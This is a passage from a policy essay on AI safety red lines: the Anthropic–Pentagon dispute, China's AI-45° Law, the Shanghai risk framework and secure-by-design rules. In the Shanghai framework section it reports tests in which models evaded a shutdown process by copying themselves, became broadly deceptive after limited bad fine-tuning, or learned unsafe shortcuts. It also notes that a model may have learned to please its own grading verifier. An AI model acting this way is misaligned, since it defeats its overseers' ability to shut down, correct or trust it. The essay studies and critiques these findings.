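- auditors who choose what to test and can publish the results;
- rapid public reporting of serious incidents, with an international capacity to respond and shut systems down.

This is much closer to an operational commitment than the Global Call. It specifies one activity and who should check, although it leaves the threshold blank and gives no date beyond "now". It also had much less support. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, and the organisations included no leading AI developer or Chinese institution. Four days is too short for a fair comparison, but a more precise demand could plausibly attract fewer supporters.

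The narrower demand also loses some of the advantages of a line. AI already helps to write the code for new AI, so "limit" implies choosing a point on a scale. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, a kind of question that "no gas" avoided. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its threshold for automated research suggest that the answer is not obvious.

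In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had neither agreed on a set of AI red lines nor begun to negotiate one. By then, more than 27 leaders had signed the Call for Control, which again refers to thresholds without setting any. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

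Governments have made more progress towards restricting how people use AI than how AI systems behave, as the EU's bans and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show. No international agreement forbids an AI system from copying itself or deceiving its developers. This is understandable, because states have long experience of forbidding people to do things, whereas a ban on a model's behaviour needs tests that researchers still disagree about.

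### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The organisers of the Global Call also cite a precedent from business. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

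These terms do rather badly on the five-part test. They specify who must refrain from what, but they set no number for "mass", and "autonomous" raises all the same difficulties as the six-hour drone. Nobody outside the department could check compliance either. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency that lawfully buys records of people's movements could use AI to build a profile of almost everyone in them. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a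 mistake. That objection would no longer apply if models improved sufficiently, so the weapons restriction was closer to a threshold than to a red line, although both sides called it a red line.

The government held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

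This argument is serious because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But it is mainly a reason to buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The legal blog Notice & Comment likewise contrasted the department's next step with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

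On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either essential or a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within a week, Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk under two different laws.

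### Two courts, two laws

The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The day after the designation became final, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its model.

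The newer law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read this law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

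Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling blocks the wider sanctions, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business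 with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the sanctions. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it shared the two red lines and that the contract protected them. The terms it published ruled out using its systems to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. In early March, after criticism, the parties added that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

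OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both say they opposed autonomous weapons while agreeing to different things. The department's existing policy allows the six-hour drone, usually after senior review, so a contract that follows this policy probably does too. Anthropic's term would probably have forbidden it.

OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearance. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to employees. But he was a rival who had just lost the customer, and Anthropic had relied on a promise it could not monitor. If OpenAI's staff can see and stop a forbidden use, its arrangement provides better checks than Anthropic's, though its prohibitions are weaker.

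### What changes when the party can withhold the product

Anthropic could refuse without anybody's consent, whereas a single objection can block a text in Geneva. Its refusal was also expensive, which made it more credible, and few signatories of the Global Call risked comparable losses. Anthropic told the California court that if the sanctions returned, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute, but a court order was suspending most of the sanctions at the time.

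Refusing works only if the customer cannot easily switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement suggests that he was at least partly right. If an equivalent model is available the same evening, a refusal mainly changes which supplier is paid. Suppliers therefore face a coordination problem, since each refusal achieves much more if the others refuse too. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees seem to have understood this when they signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

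A company has more power to refuse if its model is better than everyone else's. In April 2026, while the government was still defending the sanctions in court, its officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. This gives a company that cares about red lines an uncomfortable reason to race, because the government won't need its model if it falls behind.

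The customer can also retaliate, particularly if it is a government. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority's ruling stands, a company that openly writes a red line into a contract gives the government grounds to exclude it. Future suppliers may then leave such lines out, or word them to forbid only what is already illegal.

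Governments that want international red lines could use the same kind of power. A country that makes advanced chips could refuse to supply any developer that did not allow independent tests for self-replication, without waiting for a UN consensus. The US already withholds its best chips from China, but it does so to stay ahead militarily and economically, and China cannot regain access by meeting a safety standard.

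## December 2024: China's AI-45° Law

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, proposed a rule about the pace of progress, whereas scaling policies and red lines concern points at which a developer must do something differently. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, published in December 2024, Yang, Lu and colleagues drew a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, and argued that the two should ideally improve at the same rate, which would move a developer along a 45° line. Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director and one of the paper's four authors, had already presented the idea that July at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event.

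"Towards AI-45° Law" argues that developers have let safety fall far behind capabilities, and calls the result "crippled AI". It attributes this gap to the habit of building a model first and then patching each weakness separately.

Yang and colleagues allow some flexibility around the 45° line "within a defined range", but they don't define the range. Later papers that adopt the law don't define it either. *R²AI* (2025) tolerates temporary departures and warns against persistent ones below the line. *Physical AI* (2026) permits short-term fluctuation as long as neither capability nor safety persistently outpaces the other. A developer whose safety work had lagged for 18 months could still call the lag temporary.

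The paper also adds red lines to the graph, taken from the scientists' Beijing statement. They lie in the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low, with a yellow line before them as an early warning. The statement ruled out some abilities altogether, such as carrying out serious autonomous cyberattacks. On the graph, a system with such an ability can leave the red region if its safety is high enough, so the prohibition becomes conditional. The paper fairly describes the yellow line as a complement to responsible scaling policies.

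### The Causal Ladder

The paper proposes a "Causal Ladder" of safety methods as a practical route to the 45° line. Its model is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions about what goes together, what happens if somebody intervenes, and what would have happened otherwise. An invented medical chatbot illustrates the three layers:

- **Approximate alignment:** developers train the chatbot on good answers, from which it learns, for example, that doctors don't guess at doses.
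- **Intervenable:** a pharmacist can follow the chatbot's reasoning, stop it halfway and correct a step. This layer also includes training on human feedback and research that alters a model's internal parts to see what they do.
- **Reflectable:** before answering, the chatbot works out what would happen if the patient had kidney disease, and changes its advice if necessary.

Yang and colleagues classified OpenAI's o1, then a new reasoning model, as a basic form of the third layer. They also defined five levels of trustworthiness, from perceiving the world accurately to cooperating with people and other AI systems.

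Knowledge from a lower rung of Pearl's ladder generally can't answer a question from a higher one. The paper offers no comparable result for safety methods, so a model in its top layer could be less safe than a model in the bottom one. The layers are a reasonable way to organise research, but they don't provide the numbers that the graph's safety axis needs.

### Why 45° has no fixed meaning

The AI-45° Law is an aim, not a legal rule or an observed regularity. "Towards AI-45° Law: A Roadmap to Trustworthy AGI" says that AI development departs significantly from the 45° line. The Chinese name, which means roughly "45° law of balance", makes it clearer that the law is an aim.

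Neither axis has a unit, so the angle depends on how the tests are scored. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a capability test and 60 out of 100 on a safety test, and its successor scores 80 and 90. Capability has risen by 40 points and safety by 30, an angle of 37°, so safety is falling behind. If the testers had marked safety out of 200, the same safety scores would be 120 and 180. Safety would have risen by 60 points, an angle of 56°, and would be ahead.

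Growth ratios avoid this problem because doubling a score counts the same whatever the total. Capability has doubled while safety has grown by half, so safety has grown 0.58 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. But a safety engineer would probably count failures instead of successes. Failures fell from 40 to 10, a fourfold improvement, so by this measure safety has improved twice as fast as capability on the same scale.

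| How the tester measures progress | Change in capability | Change in safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, both out of 100 | 40 | 30 | 37°, safety behind |
| Points, safety out of 200 | 40 | 60 | 56°, safety ahead |
| Growth in successes | 2 times | 1.5 times | 0.58, safety behind |
| Growth in capability, fall in safety failures | 2 times | 4 times | 2.0, safety ahead |
| Fall in failures on both tests | 3 times | 4 times | 1.26, safety ahead |

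All five rows describe the same two models. A developer who may choose the scale can therefore nearly always report that it is complying.

It is also unclear whether a developer should be *on* the line or move *parallel* to it. If both scores are out of 100, both models in the example are above the line, with more safety than capability, but safety improved more slowly than capability between them. *R²AI* warns that rising above the line may stall innovation unnecessarily, so the same developer could be too cautious if the goal is to be on the line and not cautious enough if the goal is to move parallel to it.

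Capability also improves at different rates on different tasks. In July 2026, Zhou told a forum in Shanghai that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 per cent in a year, while the best models' completion rate for scientific discovery from start to finish had stayed at 3 per cent for 18 months (Long and Wang, 2026, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*). A tester who measured capability by programming would demand a large improvement in safety over that year, while one who measured it by scientific discovery would demand none.

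The deepest problem is that equal progress in safety and capability may not be enough. Suppose the first model in the example complies with 40 of 100 dangerous requests and does one unit of harm each time. Its successor complies with only 10 but, being more capable, does eight units of harm each time. Total harm has doubled from 40 to 80, while the safety score has risen from 60 to 90. A line at a fixed angle cannot show how much safety a given level of capability requires, which is what matters.

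The principle rules out raising capability while safety stands still or falls, on any sensible scale. It can also support comparisons, because a developer who gains more safety per point of capability than a rival will still be ahead if all the safety scores are doubled. An institution could fix the scale by convention, much as the EU chose 10^25 calculations for its rule on systemic risk. But until one does, the figure of 45° adds nothing to the advice that safety should keep up with capability. The principle also fails all five parts of the test for an operational commitment.

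### SafeWork-R1

The laboratory tried to demonstrate the law with a model, which it described in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). Its researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and gave it further training in four stages:

1. They trained it on examples of long, step-by-step reasoning.
2. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, first to improve general ability and then to improve ability, safety and values together. They chose this order because models tended to forget safety when they later trained on complex tasks.
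3. They rewarded shorter reasoning. Models often go through harmful material while reasoning even if their final answer is safe, so less reasoning gives them fewer opportunities.
4. They trained it to search for information and report how confident it was.

Much of the reward came from three "verifiers", AI models trained to grade answers. One graded safety and another graded values. The third graded knowledge and penalised lucky guesses, meaning correct answers that the model could not give consistently.

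| Test | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that use images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| Requests that are safe in one setting and dangerous in another | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Harmless text and image that are dangerous together | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Average of these four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Average of five general tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
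| Following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The laboratory's headline figure for SafeWork-R1 is an average relative improvement of 46.54 per cent on safety tests. The corresponding figure for seven general tests is 13.45 per cent. With general performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, these gains give an angle of about 74°. The percentage-point gains in the table give almost the same angle.

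The laboratory concluded that SafeWork-R1 aligns more closely with the AI-45° Law than its base model does, but the scores, taken at face value, show the opposite. The base model was almost exactly on the line, with 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, and SafeWork-R1 is well above it. The laboratory presumably believes that the base model was actually far below the line. That is plausible, but if so, these scores are not a good measure of safety.

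The work is more convincing as engineering. The researchers improved safety a lot without making the model refuse more harmless requests, which is the usual way to inflate scores on such tests. On four tests that required searching for answers, accuracy rose from 26 to 43 per cent, while the share of confident but wrong answers fell from 43 to 8 per cent. However, the score for following instructions fell by more than 11 points. The laboratory called this "no significant drop", which understates it.

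The 46.54 per cent is measured against the original Alibaba model, not a version with the same reasoning training but no safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the safety methods. The laboratory also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. In conversations of several turns, the laboratory's own safety verifier rated 90 per cent of the model's responses harmless, compared with 61 per cent for the base model. But the verifier had also supplied rewards during training, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that the verifier scores well. The researchers checked some conversations themselves and found harmful content that the verifier had missed.

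These tests also have little to do with the red lines on the law's graph. They measure whether a model identifies hazards and handles dangerous requests well. A model could score perfectly on all four and still be able to copy itself or deceive its developers.

### When safety scores follow capability

A critic could also object that SafeWork-R1 scored better on safety because it had become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared benchmark scores across dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present general capability gains as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

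The choice of safety benchmark can largely determine the angle before anyone has done any safety work, which is a serious problem for the AI-45° Law. If scores on the benchmark rise with capability, a developer will stay near the line just by building bigger models. But some benchmarks test for hazardous biological knowledge, and a more capable model will usually look less safe on those.

Ren and colleagues recommended that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability. SafeWork-R1's scores allow a rough test of that separation. Across the five models the laboratory compared with it, including the base model, ten extra points of capability were associated with about four extra points of safety. SafeWork-R1 gained 7.7 points of capability, which would account for only about 3 of its 25.8 extra points on safety. Five models are far too few for a reliable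 estimate, but this does not seem to be a case of safetywashing. A more plausible worry is that the model was trained on material similar to the tests.

The laboratory says that capability helps safety, because a more capable model understands instructions better and so avoids unsafe answers in complicated situations. But Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, reported that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. Both effects are probably real and depend on the method, which is a reason to test whether safety and capability rise together instead of assuming it.

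Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has gone further towards measuring both axes. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform combines each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards into a single risk index. In August 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that these indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. By that measure, safeguards have not kept up with dangerous abilities. The index depends on its designers' choice of scale, as the 45° line does, but Concordia had to choose one and publish it.

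### The Shanghai risk framework

In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is more specific than the law about when somebody should act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes three zones separated by yellow and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

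The red lines are specific to each type of risk, so they don't depend on an overall safety score. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers can use existing benchmarks to look for this ability, but the wording leaves open how much lower the barriers must become, though even a textbook lowers them slightly. The framework is a template for other developers, so it binds only the companies that adopt it.

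The laboratory then tested existing models against the framework in seven areas of risk and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025). No model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's opinions.

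Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026. They listed 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese ones, and revised the tests in five areas. Their main results were mixed:

- **Cyberattacks:** models had limited success in 32 simulated environments, and the researchers judged the threat of advanced autonomous attacks to be low.
- **Deception:** a model became broadly dishonest when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data in its further training was bad.
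- **Agents that learn from experience:** agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they stored memories and built tools. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.
- **Persuasion:** a new training method cut the extent to which one small model changed its opinions under pressure by 62 per cent.

The first of these was out of date by July, when OpenAI confirmed that its model had reached Hugging Face. Reports that place models in zones generally have this problem, because a green rating applies only to the models that existed when testing ended.

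The report also includes a new test for self-replication. Each model ran as a service on a computer cluster and was told to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. To succeed fully, it had to create a separate installation that the process would not shut down. Seven of the 21 model variants did so at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70 per cent. Many others kept adding copies to the installation that was being shut down.

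The researchers interpret this partly as survival-driven behaviour. But the models had been instructed to keep running, and the testers had supplied the files and computers, so the test shows competence more clearly than any wish to survive. All 21 variants also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the 13 newer models.

Liu and colleagues call current risks "manageable", but their conclusions no longer sort the models into green, yellow and red zones as the 2025 report did. This makes it harder to tell whether anything got worse in the seven months between the reports. They say the AI-45° Law guides their work, but their tests and conclusions could have been the same without it, because they assess each risk separately and never calculate whether safety has kept pace with capability.

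### How the law fits official language

The law's name and form make more sense in the context of Chinese politics. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), the historian Michael Schoenhals explained that the Communist Party governs partly by controlling language. Senior officials decide on the correct formula, or *tifa*, for a subject, and other officials and editors repeat it exactly. Officials and other readers can then learn about policy from small changes in wording, such as the disappearance of a familiar phrase from a leader's speech.

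Jinghan Zeng's *Slogan Politics* (2020) adds that a formula may have almost no meaning at first. Zeng studied foreign policy concepts such as the Belt and Road Initiative, and argued that outsiders wrongly treat them as finished plans. Leaders use them to declare an intention, test support, persuade the public and invite experts to contribute ideas. Academics, ministries and local governments then propose meanings, often ones that suit their own interests. For instance, a provincial government might claim that a railway it already wanted is part of the concept.

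The official formula for AI is "coordinating development and security", where the Chinese word for security can also mean safety. It applies to many areas of policy and is older than the AI-45° Law. The law is roughly a graph of this formula, with development on one axis and safety on the other. Researchers seeking safety funding can use the law to present their work as something official policy already requires. In Zeng's terms, the law looks like an expert's attempt to define a phrase that leaders had left open, although there is no direct evidence that this was the intent.

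Zhou endorses the official formula. In an interview at the July 2026 World AI Conference, he praised the Chinese leadership for keeping to it with rare consistency, and contrasted this with American and European policy (Fan and Jiang, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*). He said people used to think of development and safety as a tug of war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a safe foothold. A climber, he said, should neither ignore the risks to reach the top nor stand still for the sake of safety.

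The published interview does not mention the 45° line, and in it the law's best-known advocate promotes a different metaphor. A *tifa* depends on exact repetition, so this is a good reason not to call the law one. The law also lacks the authority of a *tifa*, since no senior leader is known to have used it.

Neither the official formula nor the law specifies whether development or safety should give way when they conflict. Zhou's climber has the same problem if the only way up is dangerous. In practice, growth often has the advantage. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, has the same pairing in its name. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth, and that the government probably supported the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

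Putting the formula into law does not necessarily change this. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that when China revised its cybersecurity law to mention AI, it restated the commitment to both development and safety but created no new binding duties for AI developers.

### Who took it up

The law has spread mainly through research papers, many of them from the Shanghai laboratory. The laboratory's risk framework may have spread further. According to a page about Zhou's publications at Tsinghua University, international AI safety institutions have adopted the approach in Chen and colleagues' report, but the institutions aren't named.

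The World AI Conference would be the most likely place for the AI-45° Law to gain wider uptake, since it takes place in the laboratory's home city and has strong political backing. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*). In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). According to Caixin's summary, Xi called for fairer global governance and people-centred AI, both established official themes.

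The laboratory organised the forum where Zhou gave his figures on programming and science. Much of the debate there was about safety, and Long and Wang's detailed report contains several ideas close to the law. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) distinguished AI that is afraid to do harm, AI that is unable to, and AI that does not want to, and said that most current work concerned only the first. But the report does not mention the law. Neither does a broadcaster's short report on a separate safety forum two days later, where the organisers released five studies and tools (Wang and Gao, 2026, *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*). Speakers may have used the phrase without journalists repeating it, though journalists tend to repeat phrases they know to be official.

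Government documents do not clearly adopt the 45° line either. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which an official standards body revised in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the revised version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The government issued version 3.0 a year later (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). There is no public evidence that the 45° line influenced either version.

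Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory who co-wrote the law, discussed the 2025 version on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to China Daily (2025), he described the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control as a "major leap". Wang had an official platform, but his reported remarks use the language of control that Xi had already made standard.

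Other institutions have their own images for the same pairing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, wrote in January 2026 that industry could develop well only if a "safety core" was embedded in the "development flywheel" (CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 2026). As Zeng's account would predict, the shared formula is stable and institutions compete to illustrate it. The law has not become a focal point even within China, because nobody can expect others to choose the diagonal line over the flywheel or the mountain.

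### What Chinese companies promised

In the same month as the AI-45° paper, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and research the safety of advanced systems. American companies made much the same promises to the White House in 2023. None of the Chinese commitments requires safety to keep pace with capability, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

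The commitments name the companies and list some useful actions, but set no measurable level of danger at which a company must act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that a second round in 2025 included a request for signatories to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", possibly a reference to catastrophic risks. DeepSeek was absent from this round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

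The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments have disclosed little. AI Frontiers also reported in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy everywhere. Z.ai had still not published its framework in July 2026. The companies may do more testing than they report, but they promised transparency so that outsiders would not have to guess how much.

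Z.ai has since done more. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that the company was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Staged release matters especially for a company that publishes its model weights, because nobody can recall them if a danger appears later. In November, three Z.ai employees and five people from Concordia published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It appeared 21 months after the deadline Z.ai had accepted at Seoul, and it will restrict the company only if Z.ai's managers apply it to their own releases.

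The new document cites version 2.0 of the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, from July 2026. The laboratory has therefore had at least some influence on a leading Chinese developer, but the visible influence came through its detailed framework. A company can copy a list of risks, tests and thresholds into its own procedures, but somebody has to decide what to measure before its engineers can apply a 45° line.

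## 2025: "safe by design"

"Safe by design" means building safety into a system from the start instead of adding it afterwards. People use the phrase in two senses. In the *practice* sense, designers consider safety from the first stage of their work. In the *structural* sense, the system's structure supports a guarantee about what it will do. For example, a microwave oven manufacturer meets the practice sense by having safety engineers review the first drawings. If opening the door cuts the power, the oven's structure also supports a claim that it never runs with the door open.

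Both senses appear in AI policy. The Paris Call of autumn 2026 refers to the design phase, which fits the practice sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "guaranteed safety by design" for research on systems that meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. Confusing the two senses is risky because a company can follow good practice throughout and still build a dangerous system.

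Cybersecurity had a similar phrase first, "secure by design". The British and American governments both promoted it as a practice, but only the British government turned it into law.

### The British law on connected devices

In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. The British government published a report called *Secure by Design* in March 2018, and that October it issued a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of connected consumer devices. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2019 and a fuller standard in 2020. The standard mattered because test laboratories need an exact definition of a default password.

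Few manufacturers acted voluntarily. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that only about one in ten of the companies it checked in 2018 had a public way to report security flaws. By 2021, the share was still only about one in five. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security rules have been in force since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers now have three main duties:

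- **Passwords:** each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. Manufacturers can't number the passwords in sequence or base them on public information.
- **Flaws:** manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people can expect a response.
- **Updates:** manufacturers must publish how long they will provide security updates, with an end date.

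Importers and retailers have duties too. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can stop sales, order recalls, and impose a fine of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can add up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues.

These duties cover only three of the code's 13 guidelines. Legislators left out the other ten, which is partly why "secure by design" became enforceable in Britain. Parliament also weakened one of the three it kept. The code asked manufacturers to keep software updated, but the law only requires them to publish how long they will do so. A company that honestly promises one month of updates has complied.

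### The American pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a voluntary pledge for makers of business software in May 2024, with 68 companies, according to Security Magazine. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

1. More customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
2. Fewer products have default passwords.
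3. Whole classes of software flaw become rarer.
4. More customers install security patches.
5. Each company publishes a policy that lets outsiders test its products and report flaws without fear of legal action.
6. Companies publish accurate and timely records of the flaws in their products.
7. Customers get the logs they need to detect a break-in.

Signatories promise a good-faith effort over one year. They choose how to measure their progress and can start with a few products. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that it was unclear whether signatories could also choose their goals. The fifth goal, publishing a policy, is the most definite because anyone can see whether a company has done it.

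| | UK device law | CISA pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Manufacturers, importers and retailers | Companies that choose to sign |
| Trigger | Offering a device for sale in the UK | Signing |
| Action | Three specific duties | Good-faith effort towards seven goals |
| Deadline | Before sale | One year after signing |
| Who checks | A regulator that can impose fines | Nobody |

Companies readily signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. CISA's undated *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 names, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense, gives 367 for 2026. The signatories include Ivanti and Fortinet, whose products attackers have repeatedly used to break into customers' networks. These companies may have had the most to gain from improving, but a buyer can't infer from a signature that a product is secure.

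The evidence about results comes mostly from the companies themselves. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to their accounts, with a disclaimer that CISA does not endorse them. Amazon Web Services, for example, reported that customers turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. The pledge probably explains little of this improvement, because Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would start making multi-factor authentication compulsory.

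The pledge has since lost much of its support inside the government. The two officials who led CISA's secure-by-design work resigned in April 2025, and the agency lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2025, Joe Biden ordered checks on the security statements that software suppliers give the federal government. Those checks could have made some secure-by-design practices a condition of sale, but Donald Trump cancelled them in June.

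### Why only one became law

The British rules were easier to enforce. An inspector can buy two cameras and check whether they have the same password, but can't easily tell whether a company has made "measurable progress" on a measure the company chose. The technical standard had also settled many arguments about definitions before Parliament considered the bill.

The two sponsors also had different powers. British ministers warned in 2018 that they would legislate if industry did not act, and the government had a parliamentary majority by the time it introduced the bill in 2021. CISA mostly advises and has no general authority to regulate software companies. The British law was probably also easier to pass politically because many of the devices it covers come from abroad, whereas CISA's signatories include some of the largest American companies, such as Microsoft and Cisco.

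Time is also part of the explanation. The British code took about five and a half years to become binding law, and the American pledge was only two and a half years old in late 2026. But the British government had announced its plan to legislate by early 2020, when its code was less than two and a half years old.

CISA has compared secure software to the safer cars of the 1960s, with their seat belts and crumple zones. The comparison supports the British approach better than the American one, because federal rules required seat belts in new American cars from 1968.

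### Guaranteed Safe AI

Banning default passwords makes a device safer but doesn't guarantee that nobody can break into it. Some AI researchers want the stronger, structural kind of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can't provide it, because testers may miss a serious failure. The paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

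Their alternative has three parts. An invented AI system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump shows how they fit together:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Here it describes how the patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, including how uncertain this is.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in 10,000 on any day.
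- The **verifier** checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The verifier can examine each proposed dose separately, and the pump can fall back on a standard dose if the AI's proposal fails. Nobody has to understand how the AI chooses its doses, which is a big advantage because researchers still understand large AI models poorly.

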